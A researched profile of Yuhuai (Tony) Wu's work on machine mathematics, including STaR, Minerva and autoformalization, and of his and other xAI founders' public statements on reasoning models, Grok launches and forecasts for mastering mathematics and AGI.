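# Yuhuai (Tony) Wu on AI reasoning, mathematics and AGI: public statements from 2023 to 2026

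## Wu's research on machine mathematics before xAI

Yuhuai (Tony) Wu is a machine-learning researcher who works on machines that can reason and chose to start with mathematics. According to Wu's homepage of mid-2023, Wu earned a doctorate at the University of Toronto under Roger Grosse and Jimmy Ba, did postdoctoral work at Stanford with Percy Liang and Jay McClelland, and worked at Google in N2Formal, a team under Christian Szegedy. In July 2023 Engadget listed Wu, Szegedy and Ba among the founding team of xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. Wu resigned on 10 February 2026, according to LatestLY's *Yuhuai 'Tony' Wu, Co-Founder of xAI, Resigns and Thanks Elon Musk* (2026). 鹭羽 (2026) wrote in *杭州95后小伙，5亿买走硅谷城堡*, a Chinese-language profile, that there was still no news of a new company six months later.

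Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can, though speakers set the exact threshold differently. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans across most intellectual tasks. Superhuman mathematics is the narrower ability to solve stated problems at or above the level of the best human mathematicians. It does not require any skill at choosing which problems to pose.

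Wu's homepage gave the long-term aim as "creating an automated mathematician". Three papers that Wu co-wrote between March and June 2022 are early steps towards that aim, and all three involve the same practical difficulty. A language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) can write pages of plausible reasoning, but there also has to be a way to check whether the reasoning is right.

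### Learning from answers that come out right

By early 2022 researchers knew that a language model does better at arithmetic and word problems if it writes out intermediate steps before answering. To get a model to write these steps, people either wrote thousands of worked solutions by hand or put a few examples in the prompt and accepted low accuracy. In *STaR* (short for "Self-Taught Reasoner"), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had the model produce its own worked solutions and used an answer key to pick out the usable ones. Eric Zelikman and Wu share first authorship.

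One round of the method goes as follows for two sums, 23 + 14 and 47 + 85. (The sums are invented for illustration; the steps are the paper's.)

1. The model sees a few worked examples and then tries both sums, digit by digit from the right. For the first it writes 3 + 4 = 7, then 2 + 1 = 3, and answers 37. For the second it writes 7 + 5 = 12, puts down the 2, forgets to carry the 1, writes 4 + 8 = 12 and answers 122.
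2. A program compares the answers with the key. It keeps the working for 37 and throws away the working for 122, because the right answer is 132.
3. The program then puts 132 into the prompt and has the model write the working for the second sum again. With the target in view the model has a better chance of finding the missing carry: 7 + 5 = 12, put down 2, carry 1; 4 + 8 + 1 = 13; answer 132. The program stores this working without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided.
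4. The researchers fine-tune the model, which means they train it further, on both stored solutions. The improved model then goes back to step 1 with the whole set of problems.

Zelikman and colleagues call step 3 "rationalization". They added it because, in the plain loop, problems that the model keeps failing never enter the training data, so the model can't learn from them and stops improving. Each round of training restarts from the original model to avoid overfitting.

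The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and was small even then. It initially got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round with rationalization raised that to 32%, and after 16 rounds the model reached 89.5% on sums of one to five digits. When trained to give answers without working, the same model reached 76.3%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, STaR scored 10.7%, against 5.8% for direct training. Giving the answer as a hint made little difference on these problems, as the model scored 10.1% without it.

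The method checks only the final answer, not the working. This does little harm on addition problems, where a mistake in carrying almost always makes the total wrong. It does more harm on multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among five options is right a fifth of the time, and the bad reasoning that accompanies those correct guesses goes into the training set. When Zelikman and colleagues tried to gather more solutions by making the model's output more random, they got more right answers with wrong working, and the resulting models were worse. The method also needs a model that already has some ability. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not get started even on addition.

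STaR is hard to apply to research mathematics because it needs thousands of problems with known answers, and the answer to an open conjecture is unknown. Step 3 can't be run on a conjecture either, since the hint it requires is the answer mathematicians are looking for. The experiment did show that a model can get better at reasoning from its own output, given only a handful of human-written solutions and a way to check the final answer.

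### Voting in place of checking

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, took a more direct approach by training a very large model on much more mathematics. They started with PaLM, Google's general language model, and trained it further on 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of technical text. About 21 billion came from scientific preprints and 17.5 billion from web pages containing formulas. Ordinary processing of web text removes or garbles formulas, so the team wrote its own cleaning procedure to preserve them. The resulting model, Minerva, came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. It worked in plain language and symbols, without a calculator or other software.

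The main test was MATH, a collection of about 12,000 competition problems at middle-school and high-school level. PaLM's largest version solved 8.8% of them. The largest version of Minerva solved 33.6% with one attempt per problem and 50.3% with majority voting, in which the model solved each problem 64 times, with some randomness, and the researchers took the most common final answer. Voting helps because there are more ways to get a problem wrong than right, so incorrect solutions spread across many answers while correct ones share the same answer. Using 64 attempts already gave 97% of the accuracy that far larger numbers would give.

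Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested Minerva on the Polish national mathematics exam, which about 270,000 high-school students take each year. The middle-sized model scored 57%, matching the 2021 national average, and the largest scored 65%. Wu's homepage lists Minerva's MATH score of 51% under June 2022, three years before xAI released its reasoning models, and adds that it "was predicted to happen in 2025!"

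Voting picks the most common answer but doesn't show that it is right. The team read 100 solutions from the 62-billion-parameter model to see how often a correct answer came from faulty or incomplete reasoning. They estimated that this happened in 8% of correct answers overall, but in 30% at the hardest of the five difficulty levels. That is tolerable in a school exam but not in research, where the reasoning is the result. Voting also doesn't suit proofs, which have no short final answer on which 64 attempts could agree. The team left out proof questions when it assembled its own set of 272 university-level science problems, and Minerva still got only 30.8% of the set right with voting. Lewkowycz and colleagues listed the lack of any automatic check first among the limits of their approach, and described the model as still well below human performance.

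Minerva could plausibly have memorized the test, so the team searched the training web pages for 100 of the problems on which the model's votes agreed most. They found none of them. They also reworded 20 problems or changed the numbers, and accuracy did not consistently fall. This is decent evidence that the model could work through new versions of familiar kinds of problem, but it has little bearing on kinds of problem that nobody has solved.

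Wu, the eleventh of fourteen authors, had a smaller part in Minerva than in the other two papers. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Wu helped write the text and analysed the results, including by sorting the model's mistakes and finding those false positives. Others built the datasets, trained the models and led the project.

### Translating problems for a proof checker

A formal proof is written in a computer language, such as Isabelle or Lean, so that a program can check each step. This removes the doubt about correctness that remains with Minerva's solutions. Formal proofs take a lot of work to write, and specialists have spent years formalizing single large results. Autoformalization is the automatic translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a form that a proof checker can verify. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues,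 2022) tested whether general-purpose language models could do it. Wu is the first and corresponding author, and Szegedy, who had argued for the idea earlier, is the last author.

The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's programming model, without training it for the task. They gave it a few problems written in both English and Isabelle, then a new problem in English, and had it continue the pattern. Competition questions usually ask for a value, whereas a formal theorem has to assert something, so the researchers added the known answer to each question. One success was a problem from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that no function *f* from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies *f*(*f*(*n*)) = *n* + 1987 for every *n*. Codex wrote a theorem that assumes such a function exists and has "False" as its conclusion, which is the correct way to state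 the problem in Isabelle. Codex's success surprised the researchers because there was hardly any text on the web that paired English with Isabelle.

They then checked 150 translations by hand and found 38 perfect, or 25.3%. Most failures came from a mismatch between everyday mathematical words and Isabelle's definitions. For example, the model often failed to match "the greatest possible value" to the Isabelle function for a maximum. In another case it invented the term "linear", which Isabelle did not have. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of the field, calls the paper a first systematic attempt to translate mathematical statements with large language models.

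A quarter is a poor rate for a translator, but the translations turned out to be useful as exercises. Codex translated 3,908 problems, of which 3,363 were at least grammatical Isabelle. Thor, a theorem prover that Wu had helped to build, tried to prove them all. It managed 782, and Isabelle confirmed each proof. The team trained Thor on those proofs together with its original library of human ones, sent it back to the same problems, and this time got 1,011. After two rounds Thor's success rate on the test half of miniF2F, a benchmark of formal competition problems, had gone from 29.9% to 35.2%. (The abstract's starting figure of 29.6% is the previous record, which belonged to a different system.)

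Bad translations made good training material because Isabelle checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given, without access to the English original. A mistranslated problem that happens to be true can still yield a valid proof, and a prover can learn from that proof. Isabelle's inability to detect mistranslations is a serious weakness for a mathematician who wants to know whether a particular theorem holds, since a valid proof of the wrong statement is of little use to them.

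This design comes closest of the three to research mathematics, because a proof checker needs no answer key and works the same way on a school exercise as on an open conjecture. But the 2022 experiment translated only statements, not proofs, and Wu and colleagues showed that the model failed on more advanced material. Given the standard topology theorem that any product of compact spaces is compact, Codex confused a product of spaces with other kinds of product. Wu and colleagues also wrote that translating whole theories, including definitions, would need new research ideas. They still hoped for a feedback loop between translation and proving with "the potential of reaching human level capabilities in both respects", but gave no date for it.

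### The same loop in later reasoning models

In both STaR and the Thor experiment, a model makes attempts, an automatic check marks them, and the model trains on those that pass. A large part of the industry now works this way. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out and check intermediate steps before it answers. A common way to make one is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model tries problems and gets a reward whenever an automatic check finds the answer right. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), where the reward is a fixed positive number for a verifiably correct answer and zero for anything else. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model, learned to reason from such rewards with no human-written reasoning to copy.

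Zelikman and colleagues saw the connection themselves and wrote it down. Let $x_i$ be a problem, $y_i$ its correct answer, and $\hat r_i$ and $\hat y_i$ the reasoning and answer that the model $M$ produces. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then the direction in which to adjust the model to earn more is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\;\nabla \log p_M(\hat y_i, \hat r_i \mid x_i)\,\big].$$

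The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise. Wrong attempts therefore contribute nothing to the sum, and training makes correct ones more probable. STaR does this when it discards the working for 122 and trains on the working for 37. It approximates the formula by using only the model's single most likely attempt at each problem, instead of averaging over many, and by taking several training steps on the same batch of solutions.

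STaR also differs from later methods. *ExPO* (2025) points out that STaR uses only supervised fine-tuning (training on a fixed set of examples), while later methods use reinforcement learning. The hint in step 3 is also not part of the standard recipe. According to *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), the methods share a dependence on a right-or-wrong check of the answer. The loop predates STaR, and the STaR paper credits expert iteration, a technique from 2017. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) places STaR among several methods that train a model on its own verified output. Wu was an early contributor, among many others, to the approach behind today's reasoning models.

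Wu was also second of five authors on *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in *Nature* six months after xAI's launch. The paper describes AlphaGeometry, a system in which a language model suggests extra points to add to a diagram and a symbolic program works out the consequences. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, while the best earlier method had solved ten.

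According to Wu's later homepage, Wu is "an author of / core contributor to" all four systems. Judging by the author lists, "core contributor" fits STaR and the autoformalization paper well but Minerva rather loosely. LatestLY counts STaR, Minerva and AlphaGeometry as part of Wu's work on Grok, xAI's model, although the first two predate the company and AlphaGeometry was a Google DeepMind project.

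Newer systems overtook all of these scores long ago, but the translation problem lasted longer. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write proofs in Lean by reinforcement learning. When Google DeepMind entered it for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, human experts still translated the five non-geometry problems by hand, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. By April 2026, researchers were using AI agents to formalize complete proofs, a task that Wu and colleagues had left aside in 2022 (*Just Type It in Isabelle!*, 2026).

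## What Wu has said at events, in interviews and in posts

Wu's recorded remarks about where this research is heading run from February 2023 to February 2026. They are two press quotations from before xAI's launch, a few minutes of live audio, a forecast that a journalist passed on, remarks at two product launches and a resignation post. Wu doesn't give a date for AGI, use the word "superintelligence" or discuss the safety or risks of AI in any of them, but may have said more in other talks or posts on X. Several of the remarks are known only from machine-made transcripts or other people's retellings, so their exact wording isn't always reliable.

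### Before xAI: the aim to "solve mathematics"

In February 2023, while still at Google, Wu said of language models, "We want it to understand what it's talking about," adding that a model "that just talks like a human" was not the goal (Quanta Magazine, *To Teach Computers Math, Researchers Merge AI Approaches*). Wu said the internet is full of mathematics in ordinary language, but "essentially you can't do reinforcement learning with it", because there is no automatic way to mark a model's attempts. Proof assistants, the programs that check formal proofs, can mark every attempt but "have little data to train on". Wu wanted "some kind of bridge" between the two.

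Under the plan Quanta Magazine described, a system like Minerva would first translate a problem from English into formal code, a step called autoformalization, then solve it and check the solution with a proof assistant such as Isabelle. The result of that check would serve as the reward in training, much as winning or losing does for a program that learns Go. Wu did not define "understanding", but the plan makes Wu's use of the word more concrete. A model trained this way would at least have to produce valid arguments, whereas Minerva could reach a right answer through bad reasoning and had no way to detect the error.

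In the same article, Quanta Magazine reports that AI researchers see mathematics as the hardest subject. They think a machine that can reason well about it should also pick up other skills, such as programming or medical diagnosis. That idea would connect Wu's research to AGI, but the article attributes it to AI researchers as a group and quotes Wu only on mathematics.

In July 2023, the week xAI launched, Semafor reported that Wu had earlier told The New York Times he wanted to use machine learning to "solve mathematics", which has become his best-known phrase. Only those two words are quoted from Wu, and the description that follows, of an AI that can "decipher theorems on its own", is the reporter's. That description could mean finding proofs of known theorems, finding proofs of open conjectures, or deciding for itself what to prove.

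Semafor also spoke to Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, who thought AI was not yet capable of the reasoning that advanced theorems require. Part of the problem was a shortage of data. Kontorovich estimated that about 10 million lines of formalized mathematics existed, while ChatGPT had trained on trillions of lines of human language. Wu had named the same shortage five months earlier. It was still uncertain whether automatic translation would become good enough to fix it.

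### "Not far from our dream"

On 14 July 2023 Musk and the founding team introduced xAI in a live audio session on Twitter Spaces. A machine-generated transcript on Readwise mostly lacks speaker labels, and only two passages are clearly Wu's. One follows the words "handing it over to Tony Wu", and the other is his answer when someone, probably Musk, urged the founders to brag a little.

In the first passage, Wu described a dream "to tackle the most difficult problems in mathematics with artificial intelligence". Wu called this very ambitious but said breakthroughs in the previous year had "made us really convinced that we're not far from our dream". The "us" includes Szegedy, whom Wu had just described as a close friend and long-term collaborator. With xAI's talent and resources, Wu was "super hopeful that we will get there".

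This is the strongest statement Wu himself has made about how near this is, but it is vague. "Not far" could mean two years or fifteen. Wu did not name a problem whose solution would fulfill the prediction. Tackling problems "with" artificial intelligence could mean that a machine works alone or that it serves as a very capable assistant to a mathematician.

Wu gave his reasons for this confidence in the second passage. The first reason was Minerva, which he said had achieved very high scores in high-school exams, "actually higher than average high school students". The published figures support the comparison with average students, at least for one exam in one country. Minerva scored 65% on the Polish national exam, eight points above the average student score for 2021. Quanta Magazine identifies the exam as the 2022 edition, which came out after the team had finalized Minerva's training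 data. That guards against memorized answers, but the average came from students who took a different edition. "Very high" is a stretch for 65%, which Quanta Magazine called "a decent score for a real student".

The second was converting "natural language mathematics into formalized mathematics", which Wu valued because it grounds the facts and the reasoning. The 2022 evidence for this was weaker, since Codex had translated only about a quarter of the school-level problems perfectly. Wu said xAI was now pushing "almost a hybrid approach of these two", which sounds like the bridge from the February interview.

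Both results were real progress. Minerva had reached a score three years before forecasters expected it, in 2025, which gave Wu some reason to expect more rapid improvement. But a system that does somewhat better than a typical school-leaver is still very far from solving the hardest problems in mathematics, and Wu did not explain how systems would get there. His optimism rested much more on the rate of improvement than on the level the systems had reached.

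It is easy to misattribute other people's words to Wu when reading the transcript. After a speaker says "I'll hand it over to Tony", Szegedy speaks instead, explaining that he and Wu have swapped places, and then talks about seven years spent on an AI "as good in mathematics as any human". Later, somebody says that xAI cares about mathematics because a computer can verify a proof automatically, and that the company would later try to extend this ability to fuzzier subjects. Somebody else compares AI safety to rocket engineering, where engineers need to know how the rocket works. Either speaker could be Wu, and the first remark would fit his research well, but there is no way to tell from the text. The 2029 date for AGI mentioned during the session was Musk's guess.

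### A forecast of two to three years

The only forecast with a time limit attributed to Wu is second-hand. It appears in Scientific American's *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*, a June 2024 interview with the mathematician Terence Tao. The interviewer, Christoph Drösser, told Tao about a conversation in which Wu and Szegedy had said that mathematics would be "solved" in two to three years in the same sense as chess, meaning "that machines will be better than any human at finding proofs".

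This is much more definite than "not far from our dream". It also fits the definition of superhuman mathematics almost exactly, since it concerns finding proofs, not choosing what to prove. (The comparison with chess works only in the everyday sense that no human can beat the best programs. In game theory, solving chess would mean knowing the outcome of perfect play, which nobody does.) Being better than any human at finding proofs would not amount to AGI, and nothing in the exchange suggests that Wu or Szegedy thought it would.

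Drösser was summarizing what two people said, from memory or notes, in an interview that the magazine then edited. Wu may have agreed with every word, or he may have been less confident than his colleague. The date of the conversation is also missing, so it is unclear when the forecast period ends. If the three spoke around xAI's launch in mid-2023, the two to three years ended between mid-2025 and mid-2026, but the forecast runs until mid-2027 if they spoke just before the interview came out.

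Tao didn't accept it. He expected AI to become a useful "co-pilot" within three years, able to fill in a step that a mathematician believes but can't quite prove. "I don't think mathematics will become solved," he said, though he allowed that another major breakthrough might change this, and he called the time frame "maybe a little bit aggressive". His reasons came out over the rest of the interview:

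- To prove a hard conjecture, mathematicians first break it into smaller pieces, and it is much easier to end up with harder pieces than with simpler ones. AI had shown no sign of being better at this than people.
- Published proofs are a poor record of how mathematicians think. They leave out the intuition, which people pass on in conversation and lectures, and above all the failed attempts and how somebody repaired them.
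- If AI did learn to do today's mathematics, mathematicians would move on to a higher kind, for example by directing machines that prove hundreds or thousands of theorems at a time.

The second reason is a strong objection to a model that learns only by reading papers, but a weaker one to the approach Wu favoured, in which a model makes its own attempts and mistakes and a checker marks them. The first reason is harder to answer. A proof checker can confirm that a finished step is valid, but it can't help choose which step to try, and a model that never completes a proof of a hard conjecture never earns a reward for one. In 2024, whether training on easier problems would teach a model to break up hard ones still had to be tested by experiment. Tao's third point disputes only the word "solved" and does not contradict the forecast.

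### The Grok 3 and Grok 4 launches

After that, Wu's public remarks were mostly about products. He appeared as a member of the reasoning team in xAI's livestream presenting Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025) reported that the company promised "advanced reasoning abilities" and further improvement through reinforcement learning. According to Business Today's *The Birth of Grok-3*, Wu said that besides producing answers, a good model must criticize its own work, verify solutions, backtrack when a line of reasoning fails, and reason from first principles.

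The gist of Business Today's account is probably right, but the wording isn't safe to quote, because the article presents the launch as a dramatic scene, with smirks and a gasping crowd, and its dialogue reads like paraphrase. Coconote's *Gro 3 Presentation Overview* (2025), machine-made notes on the video, also lists first principles and self-critique among Grok 3's features but doesn't name a speaker.

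If Wu did put it this way, the emphasis had changed since 2023, when a proof assistant was to check each step. At the Grok 3 launch, the model itself did the checking, as part of the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This works for subjects that no proof assistant covers, but a model can accept its own mistakes, whereas the proof assistant Isabelle rejects invalid steps.

Wu had a larger part in the launch of Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025) includes a full machine-generated transcript of the livestream. It labels Wu "Speaker 3", but uses the same label for a visitor from another company and somebody in a voice demonstration. Wu's main section is easy to identify because Ba introduces "Tony" just before it and the talk then follows a series of slides.

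Developers train a model like Grok first by pre-training, in which it learns to predict text, and then by reinforcement learning, the loop that Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had tried on small sums in 2022. Wu said that the step from Grok 2 to Grok 3 had mainly scaled up pre-training, while the step from Grok 3 to Grok 4 put "a lot of compute into reasoning and RL", as R&D World quotes him (the machine transcript has "reasoning in area"). TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025) reported that xAI had spent as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, and called this a first in the industry.

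Wu then went through Grok 4's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that specialists wrote across more than 100 disciplines. His examples were a problem about natural transformations in category theory, one about a type of organic reaction, and one about identifying the open and closed syllables in a Hebrew text. He said that every question was at PhD level or beyond, and that most models had scored in single digits when the exam came out earlier that year.

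The scores depend heavily on the conditions:

- Without tools, Grok 4 solved "a quarter" of the problems. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* gives 25.4%.
- With tools such as web browsing and a code interpreter, a single copy of the model reached about 40%. Grok 3 could use tools too, but unreliably, because xAI had not trained it to. For Grok 4 the company made tool use part of the training.
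- With several copies at work in parallel, a version that xAI sold as Grok 4 Heavy, the score rose above 50%, but only on the questions that consist purely of text.

On the full set, which includes images, Wu acknowledged "a little dip" and expected much higher numbers "in a very short time". This was the closest he came to a forecast in his part of the launch, and it concerned how well Grok reads images. TBPN Digest reports 44.4%, against 26.9% for the next-best model, but doesn't say which version of Grok 4 scored this. It is probably the Heavy version's score on the full set, since it is higher than Wu's number for a single copy and lower than the text-only number.

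So Grok 4's headline score was about twice what the model scored by itself. Part of the difference came from looking things up and running code, and part from using roughly ten times as much computing power on each question. Musk explained during the launch that the parallel copies compare their work before they settle on an answer, because often only one copy has found the trick. A majority vote, which Minerva took over 64 answers, would throw that copy's answer away.

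Wu also reported a perfect score for Grok 4 Heavy on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. TBPN Digest took this as a sign that the questions had leaked into the training data. The suspicion is reasonable because the competition had been held five months earlier, but the score doesn't prove a leak, since a good enough model would also answer every question correctly.

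None of these tests measures progress on the dream of 2023. Only some of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam are mathematical, and the specialists who wrote them already knew all the answers, so a model can do well without finding anything new. Wu didn't claim otherwise. After Musk predicted that Grok would discover new technologies within about a year, and very likely new physics within two, Wu next returned to the slides and explained the training.

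Wu said at the launch that, besides computing power, xAI had to "unblock" a data bottleneck. Reinforcement learning needs problems hard enough to teach the model something, each with a "reliable signal" of whether the model got it right. As the model improves, fewer problems remain challenging. xAI's account of Grok 4 describes a "massive data collection effort" to extend such checkable problems from mainly mathematics and programming to many more domains.

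In 2023 Wu worried about a shortage of formal mathematics to train on. By 2025 the worry was a shortage of sufficiently hard problems. This is a reason to doubt forecasts that simply extend the recent trend, because as a model improves, more of its training problems become too easy to improve it further. Mathematics may be less affected than other subjects because it has an endless supply of open problems, and a proof checker can check attempts at any that someone has stated formally. But a model can't learn from these problems until it can solve some of them.

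Wu did not mention safety in his remarks, although earlier versions of Grok had recently drawn criticism for antisemitic replies and references to Hitler. Musk never mentioned the matter, as Engadget pointed out in the full headline of *Elon Musk spent almost an hour talking about Grok*.

### Leaving xAI

Wu announced his resignation from xAI on X on Monday, 9 February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). LatestLY gives the date as 10 February, probably because it used Indian time. Wu had led the company's reasoning team. Ba left the next day, the sixth of the twelve founders to go, and at least six other researchers had left within a few weeks.

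Most of the post, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Can’t Stop Bleeding Cofounders*, is a farewell to colleagues. Wu also wrote that it was time for a "next chapter", in an era when "a small team armed with AIs can move mountains and redefine what's possible".

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Leadership Shakeup Deepens at xAI as Two Co Founders Exit* found the tone similar to that of Ba's farewell post, but the content is quite different. Ba predicted that AI would probably begin to improve itself within twelve months. Wu gave no timetable, and his sentence is about what people can do with AI, since the small team moves the mountains. The sentence is close to worthless as evidence of Wu's views on AGI, because it could equally have come from someone who expects AGI soon or from someone who has noticed how much code a few engineers with good AI agents can now write.

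The sentence fits a plan to start a small company. Six months later, according to 鹭羽's profile, there was still no news of one. The quoted parts of the post don't indicate whether Wu's next project is related to mathematics.

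## How Szegedy and the other xAI founders put the same claims

xAI had twelve founders, and several of them went further than Wu in saying what machine mathematics would lead to. Most of their statements come from the company's launch session in July 2023. In the table, "none found" means that there is no known public statement by that founder on the question.

| Founder | Why mathematics matters | When machines will master it | What this means for AGI |
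|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | Solving its hardest problems is the dream; proof checkers can mark a model's attempts | "Not far" (2023); two to three years, second-hand and jointly with Szegedy | None found |
| Szegedy | It covers all precise reasoning | By 2029 (forecast of 2019), later 2026 | Mastery of almost any field would demonstrate AGI |
| Yang | It is the language behind reality and science | None found | "Approaching AGI" (2023), no date |
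| Babuschkin | Possibly that computers can check proofs (speaker uncertain) | None found | None found |
| Musk | A problem like the Riemann hypothesis is a test for AGI | None found | AGI around 2029, give or take a year |
| Ba | None found | None found | AI that improves itself by about February 2027; no AGI date |

The other six founders mostly talked about their engineering backgrounds when they introduced themselves, and none of them presented mathematics as a route to AGI.

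### Szegedy's argument

Christian Szegedy wrote out his case four years before xAI existed, in a July 2019 draft titled *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2019). The draft starts from a very broad idea of mathematics that includes anything people can specify precisely, so checking that a program does its job, or working out what a physical model predicts, is mathematical reasoning. A machine that is good at mathematical reasoning in general would therefore be good at reasoning about anything formal.

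Szegedy then argued from the breadth of mathematics, which consists of many loosely connected fields, each with its own style of proof and intuitions. People spend years becoming expert in a few of them. He wrote that a system that could learn to reason in virtually any field would be "a convincing demonstration of artificial general intelligence". He thought such a system could probably learn any of the sciences as well, "once they are formalized precisely". He did not count a program built to excel in one field as a general reasoner.

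Chip design and much of physics meet that last condition. But much intellectual work begins with a vague question, such as whether a witness is reliable or what a company should build next, and most of the difficulty is in making the question precise. A machine could be excellent at formal reasoning and still be bad at this, so mastery of mathematics would be strong evidence of only one part of AGI.

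Szegedy's partial answer was that his machine would also have to read. Mathematical papers leave assumptions unstated, refer the reader to textbooks for basic definitions, and sometimes use one symbol in subtly different senses. A system that could turn them into formal mathematics would have to understand language well. He also had practical reasons for wanting a machine that could read. People would have to formalize every new subject by hand for a prover that worked only in formal language. If the prover built up its own definitions instead, its work would resemble "alien mathematics" that nobody could easily decipher.

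Szegedy still meant mostly the reading of mathematical texts, which are far more precise than most writing. Elsewhere in the draft, he claimed more modestly that the result would be a reasoning component that developers could combine with other abilities, such as perception. This claim is easier to defend because it does not treat mathematical skill as proof of general intelligence.

At the xAI launch, Szegedy called mathematics the language of pure logic and said that high-level reasoning in it would show that an AI really understands things and doesn't just imitate people. He also expected such reasoning to help with programming and, in the long run, physics.

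### Szegedy's dates

In the introduction to the 2019 draft, Szegedy predicted that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning "in the next decade", which means by 2029. He wrote that the best chance of getting there was to create "a super-human mathematician first". He was more cautious in the conclusion, where he promised a "human level" mathematical reasoning engine within the decade and said only that this "could lead to" human or superhuman artificial mathematicians and programmers.

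The published version, Szegedy (2020), is even more cautious than the draft. Its abstract calls autoformalization "a promising path", whereas the draft's abstract said it might be the most promising one. The ten-year forecast remains, but the draft's claim that autoformalization "enables" the human-level engine has become "could enable" in the sentence that the mathematician Michael Harris quotes in *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*

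Harris asked which humans Szegedy meant by "human level". He pointed out that nearly all mathematicians fall short of a Fields medallist's level. The forecast is much less dramatic if Szegedy meant the level of an average mathematician. The 2019 draft partly settles this, because its question is whether an AI will learn to reason as well as the best humans in most established fields.

Szegedy expected human mathematicians to move from solving puzzles to posing interesting questions and giving the machine general direction. He wrote that there was no known way to steer an automatic search towards interesting theorems. Harris reports a harder challenge from a colleague, Jean-Michel Kantor, who asked whether a computer could come up with the idea of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous statement about three-dimensional spaces. A machine could fulfil Szegedy's forecast of superhuman mathematics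 without being able to do this.

The ten years rested on trends. Szegedy pointed to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, and to rapid progress in language models since 2017. He also cited the first neural networks that could guide a theorem prover, and cheaper computing power. No calculation leads from these to a decade, and Szegedy himself called his arguments for feasibility heuristic. He was also frank about why mathematics might be harder than go:

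- Self-play gives a game program an opponent at its own level, and so a steady supply of problems of the right difficulty. A theorem prover has no such opponent.
- The store of known facts keeps growing, so a prover has a practically unlimited choice of moves at each step.
- One side wins most games, which makes it easy to say which positions were good. It is very hard to say how good a failed proof attempt was.
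- Go players all need much the same knowledge, while mathematical knowledge is spread over many fields.

Most proofs that machines could find in 2019 were also short. Szegedy knew of one experiment with proofs of several thousand steps, but it was in a limited setting and depended on a carefully prepared series of practice problems.

By February 2023 Szegedy had brought his date forward from 2029 to 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported. One likely reason is that translating mathematics directly into formal statements turned out to be easier than he had expected. In the 2019 draft he had written that this approach would be brittle and was "unlikely to work". He proposed a more elaborate system, in which a network would first predict a numerical representation of the formal statement and then use it to guide a search. He also thought it would be easier to work from images of pages than from their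 text. The 2022 experiment with Codex used direct translation from text, and it worked well enough to justify an earlier forecast, though not 2026 in particular.

Four years later, Roytburg (2026) referred to Szegedy's "supermathematician" in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* when reporting an AI result on the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939.

Szegedy left xAI in February 2025, according to Nolan's *X-odus* (2026). By September he was chief scientist at Morph Labs and was talking about "verifiable superintelligence", the subject of TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025). His central idea had changed little. He wanted to use machine-checked reasoning as training data for models that would surpass human scientists in specialized domains.

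Szegedy now also presented formal proof as a path to AI safety, a subject Wu does not discuss in his recorded remarks. A proof can guarantee only what somebody has stated formally, so the hard part would be formally defining "safe" for a system that deals with people. TWIML AI's summary mentions Szegedy's predictions for reaching superintelligence but gives no year, so 2026 remains the last specific year he is on record as giving.

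### Yang, and the case for starting with proofs

Greg Yang, who came to xAI from Microsoft Research, said at the launch that he was excited about creating an AI "as good as myself or even better" at creating new mathematics and new science. Creating new mathematics could include choosing the questions and inventing the concepts, which Szegedy's forecast leaves to people. If Yang meant it that way, his goal is more demanding than Szegedy's, even though he compared the AI with himself and not with the best in the world.

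Yang's reason for caring about mathematics also differed a little. He called mathematics the language underlying reality and all of science, and said he had taught it to himself from scratch after deciding as a student that he wanted to make AGI happen. His research used mathematics to explain how very large neural networks behave. *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, a forum page that reproduces xAI's summary of the event, also records his hope that this work could open new perspectives on a "Theory of Everything" in physics. Yang told the audience that this was speculative. He said the field was approaching AGI but did not say when it would arrive.

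The unidentified founder made a more practical case when answering a listener's question about models that make things up. The speaker wanted xAI to start with proofs, which a computer can check, and move on to fuzzier subjects later. This may have been Igor Babuschkin, a former physicist who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. In the introduction that is certainly his, Babuschkin talked about physics, games and understanding the universe, and did not mention machine mathematics.

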